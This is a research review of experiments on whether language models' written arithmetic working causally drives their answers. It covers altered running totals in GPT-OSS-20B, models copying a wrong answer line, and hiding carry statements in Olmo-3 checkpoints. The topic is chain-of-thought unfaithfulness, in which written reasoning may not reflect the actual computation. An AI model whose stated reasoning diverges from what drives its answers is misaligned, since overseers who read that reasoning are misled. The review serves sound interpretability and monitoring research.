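- In an Override, the sum was 148 + 753, and the running total was 548 instead of 848. The model added 50 and 3 to get 601, then gave the sum as 901, which is correct.

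The human labels cover only 60 continuations, drawn from five sums. The model labels cover far more cases, but the researchers revised the labelling prompt until its labels matched the human ones on 57 of those same 60 continuations, so the match isn't an independent check. Under that prompt, every wrong final answer was also labelled Follow Through, including any that didn't result from the altered number. Recovery and Override together make up a similar share of cases in both sets of labels (23.3% and 21.7%).

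By the model labels, 88% of continuations ended in the correct sum, and in about three-quarters of those the model corrected the error in writing. Lanham and colleagues treated an unchanged final answer after an inserted error as evidence that a model ignored its reasoning. That standard would count all of these continuations as ignored reasoning, including the ones with written corrections.

### What a correction shows

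The high rate of Correction is weak evidence that the model checks each step, since it may reject the altered step because it already has the correct sum. Kang and colleagues point out that a continuation can't be faithful if it visibly works backward from the answer, but may be faithful or unfaithful if it looks like honest checking.

A local check seems to me the simpler explanation of the paper's example, because 112 + 100 is easy, the model objected right after the false result, and it didn't need to know the final sum to do so. But the example can't rule out the other explanation, and the researchers don't distinguish between the two.

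Recovery is also weaker evidence of justification than it looks. The model can write "500 − 325" without knowing that the sum is 427, because it only needs the second number, 175, which is in the question. A model adding step by step could therefore write the same thing to repair a bad breakdown.

Override is more informative, because no step of the altered working leads from 601 to 901. The model must have gone back to the question or to an unaltered part of the text. In the paper's example, however, the model did show some doubt, putting a question mark after 901 and recalculating. Under the labelling prompt, a response counted as Correction if the model expressed doubt right after the altered number, and as Override if it did so only after giving the correct sum.

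The high rate of Correction also helps to interpret the first experiment. The template there puts a comma and then the next number after the altered result. Where that number only repeats the total, the model copied the false total every time, but it usually objected when it could write anything. The first experiment therefore measures what the model does with an error that it has no chance to dispute in writing.

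Each alteration also got just one continuation, so the labels don't show whether the model corrects a given error reliably or only some of the time. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that a single chain of thought is inadequate for understanding causal influence, because a model could have written many others, and recommends keeping part of the reasoning and sampling the text after it many times. Doing that here would give a correction rate for each sum and each altered position.

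### Changing the network layer by layer

In the remaining two experiments, the researchers examined the network's internal values at the step that adds the tens. The third experiment used activation patching. The text still read "467 + 30", but the researchers replaced the internal values at the position of 467, one layer at a time, with those from the run on 167 + 438, where the total at that position is 567.

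The model mostly wrote the counterfactual result when the values were replaced somewhere between layers 5 and 19, and mostly wrote the original result when they were replaced at earlier or later layers.

The replacement probably fails at late layers because the position where the model writes its answer has already read what it needs from the running total. The failure at early layers is harder to explain, since a replacement at the very start has the same effect as changing the number in the text. Kang and colleagues propose that the early layers check whether a number fits the working around it, and that the network relies less on a number that doesn't fit. Values taken from a middle layer of the other run would already have passed this check, because 567 was the correct total there.

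The researchers considered two places where the sign of a misfit might be stored. Later positions might detect the error by attending to the altered number in the early layers, or the network might store something at the altered number's own position. To find out, they replaced the values at every layer up to a chosen one. If later positions detected the error from the early layers, the follow rate would stay low however many layers were replaced. Instead, it rose in much the same way as before, so the sign seems to be stored at the altered number's own position. The researchers estimate that it appears at around layers 4 and 5.

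### Freezing the attention pattern

At each layer, attention sets weights that determine how much each position reads from every earlier one, and it passes on the content found there. If the network reads less from a number that doesn't fit the addition, these weights should change.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers ran the model on 20 further sums with unaltered working and saved its attention weights. They then altered the running total in the 256 original sums and ran the model on them with the saved weights in place of its own. The model now read from the same places as in ordinary working, but one of them held a false number.

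Using weights from a different sum could itself disrupt the computation, so as a control the researchers repeated the experiment with weights saved from 20 sums whose working they had also altered. In each version, they tried all 20 sets of weights on all 256 sums.

| Attention weights | Follow rate when adding the tens |
|---|---|
| The model's own, free to change | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from altered working | 14.7% |
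| Frozen, from unaltered working | 73.3% |

The follow rate rose only when the attention weights were frozen at their values from unaltered working. Freezing them at values from altered working gave a slightly lower rate than free attention, so freezing alone did not cause the rise. The network therefore attends differently when a number conflicts with its surroundings, which reduces that number's influence, and "noticing" an alteration need mean no more than that here.

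### How far the attention result can be trusted

The control doesn't rule out every side effect. It pairs a false number with weights from unaltered working, a combination the network would not normally produce, so the number might influence the answer through a path that plays little part in ordinary runs. Kang and colleagues cite Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) on this kind of problem, in which manipulating an internal value that normally doesn't matter activates a dormant pathway and changes the output.

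I think a dormant pathway is unlikely to explain most of the rise to 73.3%. The frozen weights come from the model's ordinary runs, so they mostly direct it to places it would read from anyway. And altering both copies of the running total in the text gave 100% without changing the network.

The other steps give less support. The researchers report that weights from unaltered working generally raised the follow rate, but at the step that states the sum, the rate was lower with frozen weights of either kind than with free attention. At the first addition, weights from altered working disrupted the model so much that it wrote seemingly random numbers, similar to either the original or the counterfactual result.

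The researchers suggest that the drop when stating the sum occurs because freezing damages the network's mechanisms in general, and that the original answer survives because more mechanisms support it. If so, 73.3% could be an underestimate for the tens step. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They also say that a few other steps showed similar but mostly weaker patterns, so the tens step is a favourable case.

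A further test is suggestive but inconclusive. Researchers had earlier found a direction in the internal values of reasoning models that makes them backtrack more. Kang and colleagues treated it as a measure of doubt and subtracted it from the layer 12 values at the altered number, which raised the follow rate from 21.1% to 56.6%. Adding the direction lowered the rate, and subtracting random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect.

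This might mean that the network marks the altered number as doubtful, but removing doubt may simply make the model less likely to check anything, whether or not it had marked this number. The average difference between altered and unaltered values had almost nothing in common with the doubt direction, and subtracting a scaled-up version of that difference raised the rate only to 30.9%.

### Backup mechanisms

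Networks can compensate for damage even without written text. In a 2022 study of GPT-2 Small, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when researchers disable the ones that normally do a job. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called a more general form of this self-repair the hydra effect. A component can therefore look unimportant when it is removed because another replaces it. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) lists backup circuits as one complication in testing what causes a model's written reasoning.

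Dalton also warns that a failed attempt to change how a model handles carries doesn't show that the network has no carry information.

Kang and colleagues argue that their case differs from the earlier backups in two ways. The earlier backups do the same job as the parts they replace, so the model's behaviour stays the same. Here the switch affects whether the written steps are a true account of the computation, which matters to anyone reading them. One wrong digit is also enough to trigger the switch, without removing a whole component.

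The same results could also come from a model that follows a single procedure throughout, using the running total if the nearby numbers agree and the question if they don't. An alteration would then trigger a part of the procedure that ordinary text rarely uses, without changing the procedure. Attention weights always depend on the text, so a difference in weights between altered and unaltered working is as consistent with a single procedure as with a change of mechanism.

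Under either description, a follow rate measured on contradictory text can't be applied directly to consistent text, and a test that alters one number but leaves an unaltered copy beside it will tend to understate the model's reliance on the text. The choice of description matters more for the researchers' broader claim that experiments may be unable to reveal how a model works when nobody intervenes. If the model uses one procedure for both kinds of text, we can learn what that procedure does by varying how much of the text agrees, as the researchers did when they altered both totals.

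They suggest that training encourages this behaviour. Models learn from human text, which contains small mistakes, so they must handle errors to predict it well. Training then rewards correct answers, which favours reaching the right sum despite a wrong step. Written reasoning also tends to repeat numbers, so the model can use another copy when one is wrong.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to harder problems. The researchers expect written steps to matter more there, but suspect the side effects would persist, because each step of a hard problem is still much easier than the whole. On a long addition, though, the model might be unable to recover a partial sum from the question in one go, and could then rely only on the neighbouring steps.

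### Other prompts and a second model

The researchers repeated the first experiment in three other setups. In one, GPT-OSS-20B got no special instruction. In its reasoning, the model wrote only that the question was simple and what the sum was, then repeated the sum as its reply. This suggests that the model can add such numbers without written working, although the paper does not report its accuracy when given only the question. When the researchers replaced internal values layer by layer at the step that restates the sum, the results resembled those for the running totals.

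The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which they call DeepSeek-R1, although it is much smaller than the original model of that name. In its working, it adds the hundreds, tens and units separately and then combines the results, again without written carries. It followed altered numbers significantly more often than GPT-OSS-20B did, which the researchers attribute to its heavy training on maths problems. Its smaller size or different layout could equally be responsible, since the two models differ in all three respects.

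In the setup closest to school addition, GPT-OSS-20B was told to start with the units and carry. For 214 + 491, the template adds 4 and 1, writes 5 and carries 0. It then adds 1 and 9, writes 0 and carries 1, and includes the carried 1 in the hundreds to get 705.

The written discussion describes the results for this and the other two extra setups only in general terms. Most steps were close to either entirely causal or entirely justification, whereas the results for the running totals were mixed. The researchers did not report freezing attention or replacing internal values layer by layer with this column layout, so nobody knows whether a column step that looks like justification would be causal under those tests.

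Even this setup may provide little evidence about carries. The researchers produced the altered values by changing the units digit of the second number, which doesn't affect the carry in any of the three examples they print. For instance, replacing 491 with 490 in 214 + 491 changes the written 5 to a 4 but leaves the carry at 0.

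## Does the model use the steps or copy the last number written?

Written working often ends with the answer. If the scratchpad for 167 + 338 closes with "So the sum is 505", the model can produce its final answer by copying that number, whatever it did with the columns. This makes tests that alter finished working hard to interpret. If an experimenter changes the closing 505 to 605 and the model answers 605, the model copied, because the columns still give 505. If the experimenter instead changes a carry and leaves the closing 505 alone, the model may copy the 505, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it would have reached 505 without its carries.

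Two preprints from May 2026 measured how much small open models copy the last number written. Both used GSM8K word problems with solutions in prose and equations, not columns.

### Taking the answer line away

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K solutions that had at least four steps and ended with the line "The answer is X". Each model gave a final answer in five conditions: with the solution intact, with its first, middle or last third corrupted, and with only the question. Garcia corrupted steps by swapping operators (a plus for a minus, say) and adding one to numbers. Garcia then repeated the test, replacing the answer line with a sentence that gave no answer. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B was as follows.

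| What the model saw | Answer line present | Answer line removed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact solution | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third corrupted | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third corrupted | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third corrupted | 21.0% | 92.0% |
| Question only | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Corrupting the last third of the scratchpad cut accuracy by 76 points when the answer line was present and by 4 points when it was absent. Most of the damage seems to have come from that one line, so testing only the version that includes it would make the model appear to depend heavily on the final reasoning steps.

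The 76-point drop comes from 100 problems and the 4-point drop from 300, although Garcia also describes the comparison as matched on 300. The contrast may also be exaggerated. The last third of a four- or five-line solution is only one or two lines, so few calculations may have been left to corrupt once the answer line was removed. Removing that line may also leave other copies of the answer. A GSM8K solution usually reaches its answer in its last calculation, so "74 − 35 = 39" still contains the 39 after "The answer is 39" is removed. This could also be why corrupting the middle third had so little effect.

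The replacement sentence can itself affect a model's answers. When one version included the words "Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers.

### Correct steps with a wrong answer line

A more direct test is to keep every step correct and put a wrong number on the answer line. The model should still give the right answer if it uses the steps, but repeat the wrong number if it copies.

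| Model | Gave the wrong line's answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

Most models of 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer line in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-3-mini did so in only 47%, but it solved just 33% of these problems even when the answer line was correct. The rate ranged from 6% to 48% at 14 billion parameters and was close to zero at 32 billion.

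The table exaggerates the effect of size because the models were not all given the same version of the test. On a single set of 100 problems, the Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B also depends on ignoring minus signs. If an answer of −520 doesn't count as following a line that gives 520, the rate drops to 30%. The model never gave the right answer under either rule.

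Garcia also tested every combination of correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong answer line. Qwen 2.5-3B got 95% right when the steps were corrupted and the answer line was correct, but 40% when the steps were correct and the answer line was wrong. The steps still had some influence, since the model followed a wrong answer line 56% of the time after correct steps and 95% of the time after corrupted ones.

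The model could often have worked from the steps. On 200 problems that showed the steps but no answer line, it got 58% right, compared with 6% from the question alone. When Garcia added a more strongly worded wrong answer line, the model followed it 87% of the time. Garcia also had the model write its own solutions and gave wrong answer lines to the 147 that were correct. The model followed those lines in 69% of cases.

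Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong number in 59% of cases when it was the last line, but in 2% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question.

### Three controls

Garcia recommends that every corruption study include three checks.

- Test question-only accuracy, to check that the model needs the working at all.
- Find out where the working states the answer. If it always does so in the same place, repeat the test with that statement removed.
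- Corrupt the beginning, the middle and the end separately, and report all three results. A test at one position can't separate a step the model needs from a place where the answer happens to stand.

For addition, the question-only check rules out many easy sums. The check on where the answer appears also matters for sums the model can't do without written steps, because the model can still copy a total it couldn't have calculated.

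### Copying in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied the last stage, in which a model turns finished working into an answer. For each of three small models, Liu kept the problems it had solved among the first 500 in the GSM8K test set. Liu then inserted the working into the model's output as forced text, followed by a marker that prompts for the answer. Corrupted numbers were off by about 30%, or by 1 if they were small.

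| Forced text before the answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| All numbers corrupted, answer included | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Other numbers corrupted, answer intact | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Steps intact, answer changed to a wrong number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Steps intact, cut off before the answer appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
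| Everything intact | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

For Qwen and Llama, corrupting every number except the answer barely changed their scores, while changing only the answer lowered them about as much as corrupting every number. Gemma's scores are low throughout because the forced format suited it badly. The rows use slightly different subsets of the problems.

The most informative condition cut off the working after about 80% of the text. In roughly three-quarters of the problems, one more operation would have finished the calculation. Qwen got 45% of those right, so it could sometimes complete the working, but it hardly ever did when there was a wrong number to copy.

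Liu also added a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 45" after working that already contained the correct answer. Qwen and Llama copied the added number in 87% to 95% of cases. Gemma did so in 12% to 19%, on the 196 problems where it handled the format properly. The wording around the number also mattered. When the number stood alone, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%, and both copied it about as often or less after "Note:". After "actually it should be", the rates were 77% and 85%. Qwen and Llama mostly repeat a number that the text presents as the answer, rather than whatever number comes last.

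This explains why the order of the steps matters so little to small models. With the steps shuffled, Qwen kept 68% of the accuracy it had gained from the written working, and Llama kept 83%. Nearly all the lost accuracy came back when Liu kept the step containing the answer at the end and shuffled only the others.

Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were more selective. Qwen2.5-7B copied the added wrong number only 9.5% of the time in Liu's test, but in Garcia's it followed a wrong answer line in at least 59% of cases when minus signs are ignored. This is probably because Liu's text still stated the correct answer just before the wrong one, whereas Garcia replaced the correct answer line. GPT-OSS-20B also followed a false total far more often when the correct total was not beside it.

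At least on other tasks, copying does not fully explain why written working helps. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tests questions with lettered answer options. The researchers removed statements such as "therefore the answer is C" and found that these did not account for the gain from the reasoning. They then gradually removed the text from its end and concluded that the useful information is spread throughout it. Lettered answers give a model less opportunity to copy an arithmetic result, so this finding does not contradict Liu's.

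### What a column scratchpad offers to copy

Most published column scratchpads also let the model copy a finished sum. In the 29 + 57 example from Nye and colleagues, deleting the closing "0 8 6" would not prevent this, because the column line above it already contains "8 6".

*Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) compares two column layouts for training GPT-2 Small. The basic layout writes an equation for each column, with its two digits and the carry, and then writes the sum. The recursive layout also rewrites the digits obtained so far after every column. Other designs also differ in whether they rewrite these digits.

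| Working | Is the whole sum written out before the final answer? |
|---|---|
| Scratchpad of Nye and colleagues | Yes, twice |
| Plain scratchpad prompt of Zhou and colleagues | Yes, twice |
| Detailed scratchpad prompt of Zhou and colleagues | Yes, once |
| Detailed layout of Lee and colleagues | Yes, once |
| Shortest layout of Lee and colleagues | No |
| Basic layout in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* | No |
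| Recursive layout in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* | Yes |
| Multiplication working of Zhu and colleagues | Yes, as a stated final result |
| Running totals of Kang and colleagues | Yes, twice after the last addition |

In Lee and colleagues' shortest layout, the working for 285 + 43 gives the digit 8 with carry 0, then 2 with carry 1, then 3 with carry 0. The answer is 328, but a model that copied the last number would write 0. To get the answer from the working, a model has to collect the 3, the 2 and the 8 from three different lines, in the reverse of the order it wrote them. For 922 + 244 = 1166, it must also use the last carry as the leading digit.

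Lee and colleagues used this layout when they trained a model on random digits and carries, so copying a finished sum can't explain that model's accuracy. But they were comparing how quickly models learn. No published experiment appears to have altered a carry in a column scratchpad that ends with the assembled sum, then compared the results with the sum present and with every copy of it removed. How often models copy from column working is therefore unknown. Liu's result for bare numbers suggests that models might copy a line like "0 8 6" less often than "the answer is 86". But training a model on thousands of scratchpads in which that line always matches the answer would reward copying it.

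To test whether a model uses its carries, an experimenter has to change a carry before the model writes the next digit, because a carry affects the answer mainly through that digit. Suppose the experimenter instead takes the finished working for 285 + 43, leaves out the assembled sum, and changes the tens column's carry from 1 to 0 but keeps the 3 in the next line. The model can still copy down 3, 2 and 8 and answer 328, even if it always uses its carries when writing new columns.

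Gao, for word problems, and Zhu and colleagues, for multiplication, altered a number in the working and deleted everything after it, so the model could not copy the original answer. If the altered number is a carry, and the model then writes 2 in the hundreds column and copies it into an answer of 228, the false carry determined the answer, even though the last step was copying. The possibility that the model copies an answer already written therefore weakens tests on finished working much more than tests in which the model continues from the altered point.

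### Calculating while writing, copying at the end

A model that copies its answer from the last line may still have needed the earlier lines to write that last line correctly. Garcia and Liu mostly studied how models read completed scratchpads, and Liu makes no claim about whether models calculate while writing them.

Garcia tested the writing stage separately. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own solutions to 200 problems, and Garcia stopped it after each step and made it give an answer.

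| Point at which the model had to answer | Qwen 2.5-3B accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before any step | 1.5% |
| After 1 step | 2% |
| After 2 steps | 14% |
| After 3 steps | 27% |
| After 4 steps | 24% |
| After the full solution | 56% |

Garcia measures early commitment as the share of eventually correct answers that the model could already give after its first step. The share was 3.5% for this model and 4.1% for Qwen 2.5-7B. Garcia concludes that the models work towards the answer step by step as they write, then rely on the stated answer when they read the text back.

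The low figures rule out only an answer that was ready almost at once. They don't show when the answer became available after that, and by the third step the smaller model could already answer about half as many problems as it eventually solved. The figures also come from very few cases. For the smaller model, 3.5% is about four problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 8.8%. More importantly, these models could solve hardly any of the problems from the question alone, so an early answer was rarely possible. Many models can do three-digit addition without writing anything, so the figure of under 5% can't be assumed to apply there.

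When the three models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in their working 96% to 97% of the time, and 90% to 96% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu takes this as evidence of copying, arguing that a model that calculated its answer would not make errors that so reliably match the last number. But a model that miscalculates, writes the wrong result at the end of its working and then reports it would produce the same match. The last number and the answer should agree in any scratchpad that accurately records the model's calculation.

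The same ambiguity affects Dalton's experiment, in which one version of a model receives another version's written working for addition. Dalton does not establish whether the receiving model calculates from the text, checks its own result against it, or extracts an answer the text already contains.

Probes of the network's internal state have a related problem. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes between a probe detecting the final answer partway through the reasoning and a probe detecting the candidate answer the model is about to write. A probe trained to find the final answer may be picking up the candidate instead. In a column scratchpad, this is most likely on the line that assembles the sum, where the two are the same number.

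## Which written statements about carries matter, and does post-training change that?

Zhu and colleagues altered written carries only in a small model trained on one fixed layout, and the running totals that Kang and colleagues used contain no carries. Dalton studied a general chat model that describes carries in its own words, with lines such as "Write down 0, carry over 1", and compared versions from three stages of training. Dalton hid statements about carries from the rest of the computation, had the model answer from working that was already written, and tried to flip the carry inside the network, but didn't change any digits in the text.

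### One model at three stages of training

Post-training is the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. The Allen Institute for AI published its 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct along with a saved version, or checkpoint, from each stage:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses.
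- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two responses.
- Reinforcement learning rewards its own good responses, such as correct solutions to maths problems. This stage produces the final checkpoint.

According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 65.1% to 79.6% to 87.3% over the three stages. The stages used different data. SFT started from a sister model that had already learned from long reasoning traces, and before DPO the developers filtered the chat data to discourage long replies. A difference between two checkpoints therefore doesn't show which training method caused it.

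Dalton gave each checkpoint 384 additions, 128 each with 2, 4 and 6 digits. Half were random. The others had no carry, one carry, a carry through every column, or digits that look as if they would start a long chain of carries but don't. Dalton posed each addition twice, once with the instruction "Give only the answer" and once with "Solve the problem step by step".

### Accuracy with and without working

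| Checkpoint | Sums compared | Answer only | With working | Working turned wrong into right | Working turned right into wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | 58 | 39 |
| DPO | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | 32 | 40 |
| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | 32 | 14 |

Only the final checkpoint gained significantly from its working. The test ignores sums that came out the same both ways and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. That probability is 6.7% for the SFT checkpoint's split of 58 to 39 and 1.1% for the final checkpoint's 32 to 14. After Dalton corrected for running three tests, the probabilities were 13.4% and 3.4%, and only the second is below the usual 5% threshold.

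That doesn't show that the final checkpoint benefits more from working than the SFT checkpoint does. Dalton compared them on the 290 sums that both had completed in both conditions. Working added 2.4 points for the SFT checkpoint and 6.2 for the final one. The difference of 3.8 points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 9.7, so it could easily be due to chance.

Most of the rise in the "answer only" column comes from which sums were left in the comparison, rather than from later training improving addition without written working. On those 290 shared sums, the SFT checkpoint got 86.6% right without written working and the final checkpoint got 86.9%.

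Dalton dropped every sum for which a response was still unfinished after 2,048 tokens, which happened often with the later checkpoints. Of the 128 six-digit sums, 127 remained for the SFT checkpoint, 79 for DPO and 63 for the final one. The final checkpoint lost 93 sums in total, and counting them all as failures of its written working would lower its accuracy with working from 93% to 71%. With a higher token limit, it would presumably get some of them right.

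All three checkpoints correctly answered 96.8% to 100% of the sums with a carry through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% of the sums whose digits merely suggest a long carry chain. Wang and colleagues found the reverse in other models, perhaps because some of the chains constructed for this test are easy to recognise. The test included 9999 + 1, which also appears in the model's public post-training data.

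### Answering from finished working

Dalton then had the SFT and final checkpoints write out working for 100 easier sums, 64 with two digits and 36 with four. Dalton inserted each checkpoint's working as forced text into the output of both checkpoints, which then gave an answer. In one condition, the text ran up to just before the final answer. In another, it stopped two thirds of the way through and was followed by the cue "Final answer:".

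| Checkpoint answering | Checkpoint that wrote the working | No working | Working cut at two thirds | Complete working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 99% | 19% | 89% |
| SFT | Final | 99% | 22% | 96% |
| Final | SFT | 98% | 20% | 91% |
| Final | Final | 98% | 17% | 95% |

Both checkpoints could do nearly all these sums from the question alone, and both did worse when also given written working. The SFT checkpoint's accuracy fell ten points when it was given its own working.

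Accuracy after complete working almost matches the accuracy of the working itself. The SFT checkpoint's working led to the right answer on 90 of the 100 sums, and the final checkpoint's on 97. It made little difference which checkpoint read the working. Replacing the SFT checkpoint's working with the final checkpoint's raised accuracy by 7 points for one reader and 4 for the other, and the gap between those gains was within chance. So later training seems to have improved the working the model writes more than how it reads it. In a separate test on 77 sums with four or six digits, all three checkpoints were also most accurate with the final checkpoint's working.

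The most telling cases are ten sums that both checkpoints could answer correctly without working, but for which the SFT checkpoint had written working that ended in a wrong answer. Given this working, the SFT checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums, while the final checkpoint repeated it on seven and answered three correctly. That difference is too small to show that reinforcement learning made the model less likely to repeat an answer from wrong working, since the three differing cases would all fall the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

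The model could get these ten sums right from the question alone, but false working changed its answer in 17 of 20 trials. So a model that can add without written steps may still be misled by false ones. The model tested here may have memorized some of the answers, because 76 of the 98 different two-digit sums in Dalton's main test appear word for word in the post-training data. This doesn't weaken the finding, because the model could produce the right answer either way.

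The large models that recovered from altered numbers in word problems could often still find the true number in the surrounding text. Here the model had made the mistake itself and continued from it, so the later lines were probably consistent with the mistake.

This experiment can't show that a false carry produced the wrong answers, because the model may have copied a total already written in the working. Dalton didn't sort the ten errors by type or remove earlier statements of the total.

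### Why does unfinished working hurt so much?

Models scored about 20% on the cut-off working, but would have scored 98% or 99% if they had done the sum themselves whenever the working was incomplete. In the SFT checkpoint, the average log-probability of the correct answer fell from −0.15 with no working to −6.8 with two thirds of the working, which corresponds to a fall in typical probability from about 86% to about 0.1%.

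Dalton's explanation is that unfinished working makes the model more likely to answer with intermediate numbers. Suppose the working for 167 + 338 stops after "6 + 3 + 1 = 10" and a cue for the final answer follows. The most recent numbers all come from one column, so the model might answer 10, or a number built from the digits so far. The true sum may still be recoverable inside the network even though the model doesn't write it.

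To track this throughout the working, Dalton asked for an answer after every statement in the 77 sums with four or six digits. Among traces that ended correctly, many answers were right before any working, most became wrong after the first few statements, and accuracy recovered only near the end.

Dalton also recorded when an answer became stable. If $A_k$ is 1 when the model answers correctly after statement $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the model has committed at

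$$k^* = \min\{k : A_j = 1 \text{ for every } j \ge k\}.$$

A case counts only from the point where the answer is correct and stays correct. Halfway through the working, at most 18.8% of cases had reached that point in any pairing of writer and reader, and 80% of the way through, at most 44.4% had. By the end, the share was between 40.0% and 84.4%, depending on the pairing.

So an answer that is available at the start doesn't stay available while the model writes. But a model only has to produce the whole sum in the middle of a column if it is interrupted, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about whether it uses one column to write the next.

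### Scoring each statement by hiding it

Dalton used attention suppression to find out which statements the later text depends on. The method comes from *Thought Anchors* (2025), in which Bogdan, Macar and colleagues applied it to a reasoning model's solutions to hard maths problems.

The importance score measures how much hiding a statement changes the model's predictions for the text that follows, with that text held fixed. For a hidden statement $i$ and a later statement $j$, the effect is

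$$D(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|T_j|} \sum_{t \in T_j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{clean},t} \,\|\, p_{\text{hidden},t}\right).$$

Here $T_j$ is the set of tokens in the later statement, $p_{\text{clean},t}$ is the model's probability distribution for token $t$ when it can read everything, and $p_{\text{hidden},t}$ is the distribution when it can't read statement $i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, in nats, and is 0 if they are identical. If hiding a carry cut the probability of the right digit from 90% to 45%, and one other digit had all the remaining probability in both cases, the divergence would be about 0.45 nats.

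Dalton split 202 scratchpads, written by the SFT and final checkpoints for 101 sums, into 5,598 statements. A program grouped the statements by wording, and Dalton labelled the groups by hand. The program didn't isolate statements that use a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", so a separate rule picked out 195 of them.

Statements that use a carry or split a number into its digits scored higher in the DPO and final checkpoints than in the SFT checkpoint. Statements that repeat the problem or only add formatting scored low in all three. The later checkpoints' predictions therefore depend more on the arithmetic steps in the text. This ranking excludes 3,257 statements, more than half of the total, that fell into a mixed group with no clear meaning.

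Hiding a statement mostly affected predictions for nearby statements. Predictions for the next statement changed by 0.75 nats in the SFT checkpoint, 1.32 in the DPO checkpoint and 1.42 in the final checkpoint. For statements eleven or more places later, the effect was 0.02 nats or less in all three. This resembles the school method, in which each carry directly affects only the next column.

But these figures rose for statements in general. Post-training may have made the model more confident in its predictions, which can make them diverge more when disturbed. Hiding statements near the end changed the predictions for the final answer most, but on average it made the answer in the trace slightly more likely. The DPO checkpoint also had high scores, even though its written working didn't improve its accuracy.

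### One carry statement or two?

A more realistic test lets the model write the rest of the working itself. Dalton took the final checkpoint's working for 51 four-digit sums, hid a statement that uses a carry, and kept it hidden while each checkpoint continued the working. The disruption rate is the share of sums, among those the model otherwise got right, in which the result digit for that column changed.

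Hiding the statement that uses the carry disrupted the column little more than hiding a random statement. Dalton suspected that the model recovered the carry from the line before. In the working for 167 + 338, the two lines might read:

- Units: 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1.
- Tens: 6 + 3 + 1 (carry) = 10.

If only the tens line is hidden, the units line still shows "carry 1" and the question still shows the 6 and the 3, so the model has everything it needs to work out the 10 again. If both lines are hidden, the carry is no longer written anywhere nearby, and the model must get it by adding 7 and 8 from the question.

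Dalton therefore hid both lines, a pair he calls a carry episode, and compared the result with hiding a random pair. This time the final checkpoint's digit changed significantly more often. The SFT checkpoint's digit also changed more often, but the difference was within the margin of error. The single carry statement had looked unimportant because another line contained the same information. Similarly, a false running total did not seem to affect GPT-OSS-20B until Kang and colleagues altered both copies.

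Hiding an episode also did a lot of other damage. The table shows how often each checkpoint got the whole answer right.

| Hidden text | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.9% | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| Random pair of statements | 89.3% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| Carry episode | 57.1% | 60.7% | 53.6% |

Digits outside the chosen column changed too, and the later two checkpoints more often failed to finish, so Dalton had to prompt them for an answer. Some of this is expected, because the two lines contain more than a carry. In the example, hiding them also hides the 5 that belongs in the answer. The test shows that the model relies on those lines, but can't show how much of the effect comes from the carry and how much from the other digits.

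It also does not show that post-training increased this reliance. On whole answers, the gap between hiding an episode and hiding a random pair was 32 points for the SFT checkpoint and 25 for the final one, whereas growing reliance would have widened the gap. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that the table is based on 28 sums, not the 51 in the paper's description. If so, the gaps are nine sums and seven. Dalton also reports no significant difference between the two checkpoints in the size of the effect.

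Hiding text may itself disrupt a model, because its training includes no such gaps. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this and compared their scores with those from a method that does not alter attention, in which the model rewrites the solution many times from a given sentence. The two sets of scores agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together.

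### Trying to flip the carry inside the network

Dalton trained probes to read carries from the network's activations. The table gives their accuracy for the carry into a column, averaged over all 32 layers. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value.

| Where the probe reads | Baseline | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Two thirds through the working | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
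| Digits of the answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |

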